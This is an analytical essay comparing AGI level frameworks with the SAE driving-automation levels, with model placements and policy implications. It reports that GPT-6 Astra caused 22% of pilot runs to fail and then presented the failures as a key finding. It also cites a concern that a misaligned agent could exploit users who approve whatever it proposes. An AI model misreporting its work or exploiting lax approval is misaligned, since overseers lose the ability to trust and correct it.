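Self-learning, once a level on Zhipu AI's roadmap, is now part of how the company trains its models. One model generates material, and another reviews and tests it. Software then filters the results, partly by running the code, and people make spot checks. The company also uses its models to build practice tasks for training their successors. Management calls the goal "Fully Self Training" but acknowledges that building those tasks still takes considerable human effort. This partly answers the question Zhang Fan left open in 2024. When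 people can't supply the labels, a model's progress depends on how well it can check its own work, which is also the ability required for the roadmap's top level.

The company has also dropped scientific discovery from its levels but kept it in its definition of AGI. In the filing, management describes AGI as "the sum total of human intelligence" and says it should eventually produce original knowledge on a par with the theory of relativity. This is a far higher standard than the top level, autonomous AI. A model could run a payroll department for years without supervision and never discover anything, so reaching that level wouldn't necessarily mean reaching AGI.

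### A ladder for investors

The 2026 ladder is both a business plan and a technical roadmap. Management introduced it with a formula in which the commercial value of AGI equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the scale of token consumption. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and customers pay for. More capable models can do more valuable tasks, so each token is worth more.

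Management gave rough market sizes for parts of the roadmap: about $100 billion for chat, $500 billion for coding and $5 trillion for co-work. It put the longer-term market at $30 trillion, including new operating systems and upgrades across whole industries. It gave no separate figure for agents and warned investors not to rely unduly on any of the estimates.

In the first half of 2026, Zhipu placed itself between the second and fourth levels, depending on the field. It considered coding "fully traversed", while cybersecurity had entered a trial phase at the co-work level and legal work was at an early stage.

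Management nevertheless says that the ladder "can only be climbed sequentially". Part of its case is that every sharp rise in revenue came after the models improved and could do new kinds of task. Revenue did grow to almost five times its level a year earlier, and the share from cloud services rose from 15.2% to 86.5%. But this shows that customers pay for better models, which they would do in whatever order the abilities came. The transfer of skills from coding to cybersecurity is more relevant evidence, though it is only one case.

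### Whether either company borrowed from SAE

No source here shows that OpenAI or Zhipu took its levels from the driving scale. Bloomberg's report on OpenAI does mention the car industry's rankings, but the comparison directly follows a sentence about DeepMind's levels and refers to those.

Zhang Fan's 2024 talk on Zhipu's roadmap credited OpenAI and didn't compare the roadmap with the L0 to L5 driving levels. He did call the second level "L2", as people do for cars, but the abbreviation is too common to prove a link to driving. The text of Tang's two sets of slides from 2024 contains no driving comparison either, though one Chinese slide, titled "AGI levels", is a picture and could include one. No driving comparison by Zhang Peng has been found.

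The closest parallel to the driving levels is in Tang's 2026 letter. The Standard reports that he called for "digital employees" with "autonomous-driving level productivity". Tang was using self-driving as an image of machines that work without constant help, and he didn't match any stage of AI to a level of driving.

The 2026 ladder looks more like SAE's scale than the 2024 roadmap did. At the co-work rung a professional reviews the model's work, and at the top rung nobody supervises it, much as a driver must watch the road at SAE's Level 2 but not at Level 4. However, the filing presents the ladder without mentioning driving, and a company selling AI to businesses has its own reasons to care about who checks the work, since customers save less if they must pay a professional to review every result.

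## How well the driving scale fits general AI

J3016 defines its levels, from 0 to 5, by how a person and a car divide the single job of driving. A general AI system has no single job to divide, which causes most of the problems with applying the scale to AI.

### The driving scale's features and their counterparts

| Feature of J3016 | Counterpart in general AI | Whether the AGI scales supply it |
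|---|---|---|
| One task, driving | An open-ended range of tasks | DeepMind has a generality axis with two values. OpenAI and Zhipu don't state the range. |
| A known end state | No agreed end state | Each scale has its own top level. |
| A limited domain | The work, tools and settings a developer has designed a system for | No |
| A named party for fallback | Whoever takes over when the system gets stuck or goes wrong | DeepMind's autonomy table gives roles but no fallback. Zhipu's 2026 ladder has a professional reviewing the work at one level. |
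| A level for each feature, not each car | A level for each use of a model | Only DeepMind's autonomy levels work this way. |

SAE's highest level, Level 5, covers only the conditions a skilled human driver could reasonably handle, while DeepMind's top level requires an AI to outperform all humans and has no upper limit.

The missing domain matters because AI abilities are uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two models on an index of benchmark scores from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering. SAE would want the domain stated along with the level. Stating the domain is harder for a chatbot than for a car, which can detect that the freeway is ending. Users can ask a chatbot for anything, and often neither they nor the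 developer can tell beforehand whether it will handle a request well.

Fallback is a problem too. A car that can't continue can usually stop somewhere safe, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than before. A Level 3 car also alerts the driver when it is time to take over, whereas the user of an AI agent may not realise it. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to step in.

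### Placing Claude Fable 5.2 on three scales

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, makes a good test case because the evidence points both ways.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, credits Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics and calls some original academic research it did "actually interesting and useful".

In ordinary office work, by contrast, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for employees on any of them. An earlier round in October had 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of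 an employee's grading criteria. Anything short of 100% means a person would have to reject or revise the work.

"None on any task" understates what AI can already do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

| Scale | Best-supported placement | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, performance | Level 2, Competent | Whether it judges its own work well enough |
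| OpenAI, July 2024 | Level 4, Innovators | Whether it has reached Level 3, Agents |
| Zhipu, December 2024 | Level 3, using tools | Whether its training counts as self-learning |

DeepMind's Level 2 requires a system to match the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, used the higher standard of matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it, which suggests that the model meets Level 2. The Epoch results don't contradict this, since Epoch's researchers are probably well above the median of everyone who can do research. But those results do make it hard to claim Level 3, the 90th percentile. The physics results don't support that claim, since they cover only one field.

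A strict rater could still keep Fable 5.2 at Level 1, because DeepMind counts metacognition, which includes recognising one's own limits, and Mollick found Fable weak at it. When asked to turn a notoriously hard literature course into an engaging website, Fable first produced an accurate but joyless site, then a children's game. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but never detected one on its own.

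On OpenAI's scale, the discoveries satisfy Level 4 even if that level requires a system to invent something rather than just help. There is weaker evidence for Level 3, which requires a system to act on a user's behalf for several days. Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would make $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of human attention a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced a plausible plan, but Mollick stopped it before it could try to run the business. OpenAI reports that its own GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but the tasks took about 40 minutes each, far less than several days.

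Zhipu's 2024 scale leads to a third answer. Fable clearly uses tools, which is one of the scale's levels. It worked out how to control a small light-up keyboard by reading the code of two apps, then wrote six games for it. The next level, self-learning, is about how a model acquires its knowledge, which a user can't see from its answers.

The scales give different results because they measure different things. DeepMind's scale measures breadth, so weak areas keep a system at a lower level. A system can reach OpenAI's fourth level with a single discovery, even in a narrow field. Zhipu's fourth level concerns a learning process, and DeepMind deliberately excludes such processes from its definition of AGI.

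Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's scale can't be used to confirm or refute that claim, because it doesn't mark any level as AGI.

### Whether the stages must come in order

OpenAI's scale puts reasoning before agents, and agents before invention. Zhipu's 2024 roadmap similarly puts complex problem-solving before tool use. AI development has not closely followed either order.

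Language models could use tools before reasoning models appeared. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) lists Toolformer among the milestones for AI agents. Toolformer showed in 2023 that language models could teach themselves to call outside software, more than a year before o1, the model that Sam Altman placed at OpenAI's reasoning level.

AI systems have started making scientific discoveries before agents can do office work without supervision. One likely reason is that some discoveries are easy to check. For example, a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in Lean, so a failed attempt wastes time but doesn't end up in the result. Most work has no such safeguard. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited the amount of text they could produce so tightly that 22% of the runs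 returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

The stages still have some order, which is the best defence of the roadmaps. An agent that works for days has to plan and use tools, and adding memory or stronger reasoning to a model often makes greater independence possible. Even if the stages do not follow a strict sequence, a company that wants such agents has reason to fund memory and error recovery now, and an investor can ask which products depend on them.

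A rough order is less useful for deciding what to prepare for. A government that expected dependable agents to come before AI-made discoveries would have prepared for the discoveries too late. Investors may also do better to track individual tasks. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand tasks over to AI one at a time, as it becomes good enough at each, and Epoch has already partly automated its basic charts.

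### Grading agents by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does. Their scale keeps J3016's division of work between human and machine, which the companies' scales leave out, although they don't present it as derived from J3016. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they keep one agent's model and tools the same and ask it at every level to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

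| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the tasks, and the user can edit or take over the agent's work. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can comment or pause it, but may be unable to take over. |
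| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, permission for important actions, or help when it is stuck. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and switch it off. |

The names are easy to confuse with DeepMind's, where "Consultant" describes the AI.

Level 4 has much the same weakness as SAE's Level 3, because it relies on someone who has little to do until a request arrives. Feng and colleagues worry that such users will approve whatever the agent proposes, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this.

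They also propose something close to SAE's operational design domain. An outside body would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate.

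The proposed test is less convincing. Evaluators would first run the agent with no help, then add more human involvement in each round until it passes a set score. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. But this partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. If the tasks were easy enough, almost any agent that doesn't stop to ask for help would be rated Level 5.

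### A roadmap for robots

In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) name the driving levels as an inspiration and match each of their five stages for robots to a stage of driving.

| Level | What the robot can do | Their driving comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task, such as grasping objects | Simple tasks, such as speed control |
| 2 | Sequences of simple actions, such as grasping and then cutting | Combined tasks, such as parking |
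| 3 | Many types of task, but not reliably new ones | Complex tasks under human monitoring |
| 4 | A broad range of unfamiliar tasks | Most driving, with minimal human intervention |
| 5 | Almost any everyday human need | All driving, with no human intervention |

The higher levels also require more senses, faster reactions and more human-like cognition, including self-awareness at the top level. In 2025 Wang and Sun placed the field between Levels 1 and 2. Robots could grasp objects under changing light and against new backgrounds, but couldn't switch between very different kinds of task.

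Wang and Sun's comparison gets J3016 wrong. They use the driving levels to rank tasks by difficulty, but SAE's levels describe how roles are divided between the person and the car. At Level 3 nobody has to monitor the road, and at Level 4 nobody has to intervene. Parking can therefore be a Level 4 feature if the car does it alone. Their roadmap may still be a sensible account of what robots need to learn, but it keeps little of SAE's division of roles.

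### Profiles instead of a single level

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE scale openly, but only for autonomy. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind. They add three more scales:

- Efficacy is how much the system can change, and whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on the physical world.
- Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple aim to breaking a vague objective into many smaller ones.
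- Generality has six levels, from no ability at all to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

Their ratings for four systems, each from 0 to 5, form a profile:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is more independent than Claude and can do more physical harm, but its abilities are narrower. Ranking the two on a single scale would require weighing generality against independence, and the right weighting depends on the purpose of the ranking. A regulator worried about accidents would look at efficacy, while an economist studying jobs would care more about generality. A system's profile also depends on its setting, since the same model can gain efficacy when a developer connects it to new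 tools.

The profile leaves out how well a system does its work. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, but its row doesn't show this. J3016 also leaves out performance. Anyone choosing a system for a job would need to add something like DeepMind's performance thresholds.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) turns ten such dimensions back into one number with a weighted geometric mean, which penalises uneven systems. With two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1, an ordinary average gives 0.5, but the geometric mean is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3. A system that excels at mathematics but can't plan a week's work therefore gets a low score instead of a middling one. Choosing the weights still requires a judgement about which dimensions matter most.

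### The case against AGI as a goal

A better scale would not answer critics who think AGI is the wrong destination. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same term for different goals and assume they agree.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't prove anyone wrong.
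- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals win.
- The promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for.
- The people and disciplines affected have little say.

One of their examples is a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that OpenAI will have achieved AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is very different from OpenAI's public definition. They recommend pursuing many specific goals at once, with wider participation in choosing them.

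If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right, a roadmap to AGI makes a disputed goal look settled by numbering the steps towards it. This criticism applies most strongly to the OpenAI and Zhipu ladders, where every stage leads towards one goal. It hardly applies to J3016, because automating driving is the kind of specific goal these critics recommend. It also applies little to Feng's levels, since they don't lead to AGI.

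Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat DeepMind's framework as a serious alternative to their view. They accept that it separates disagreements that other definitions conflate, and that standards like SAE's could make values explicit by naming the risks they address. They also concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they argue that a single unifying goal still conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the term "AGI" attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. The second point is persuasive about public debate, but it supports choosing a different name as much as it supports abandoning the levels.

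### Levels for policymakers

The case for shared levels is strongest in regulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, rules may treat very different agents alike, which would burden harmless ones and leave dangerous ones with too little oversight. Liu, Saxena and Asthana cite J3016 as evidence that such a scale can provide a basis for regulation and industry practice. But J3016 helps lawmakers because it specifies who is driving, and the label "Competent AGI" doesn't specify who is responsible.

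Levels based on ability are also becoming harder to apply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A regulator can check whether an agent must ask permission before spending money more easily than it can measure these abilities.

Unlike the driving-automation levels in J3016, which require no precautions, biosafety levels specify the precautions a laboratory's staff must take, such as protective equipment and controlled access. More dangerous organisms require a higher level. Anthropic modeled the safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on this system, linking more dangerous AI capabilities to stronger safeguards.

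This approach still depends on choosing the right trigger. Feng and colleagues object that the trigger in company safety policies is often whether a system can complete a risky task by itself. An agent that needs one click of approval would not meet that condition, but it would be almost as dangerous with a user willing to click.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana combine the two ideas by attaching precautions to Feng's levels. Levels 1 and 2 indicate low risk and call for documentation and audit logs. Levels 3 and 4 indicate medium risk and add measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Level 5 always means high risk and calls for external checks. They also score each agent on twelve other risks, and a high score on any one of them puts it in the top tier. This rule prevents low scores on other risks from offsetting a serious danger, but it can also put an assistant with access to regulated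 data in the same tier as a fully autonomous agent, even if a person approves the assistant's every action.
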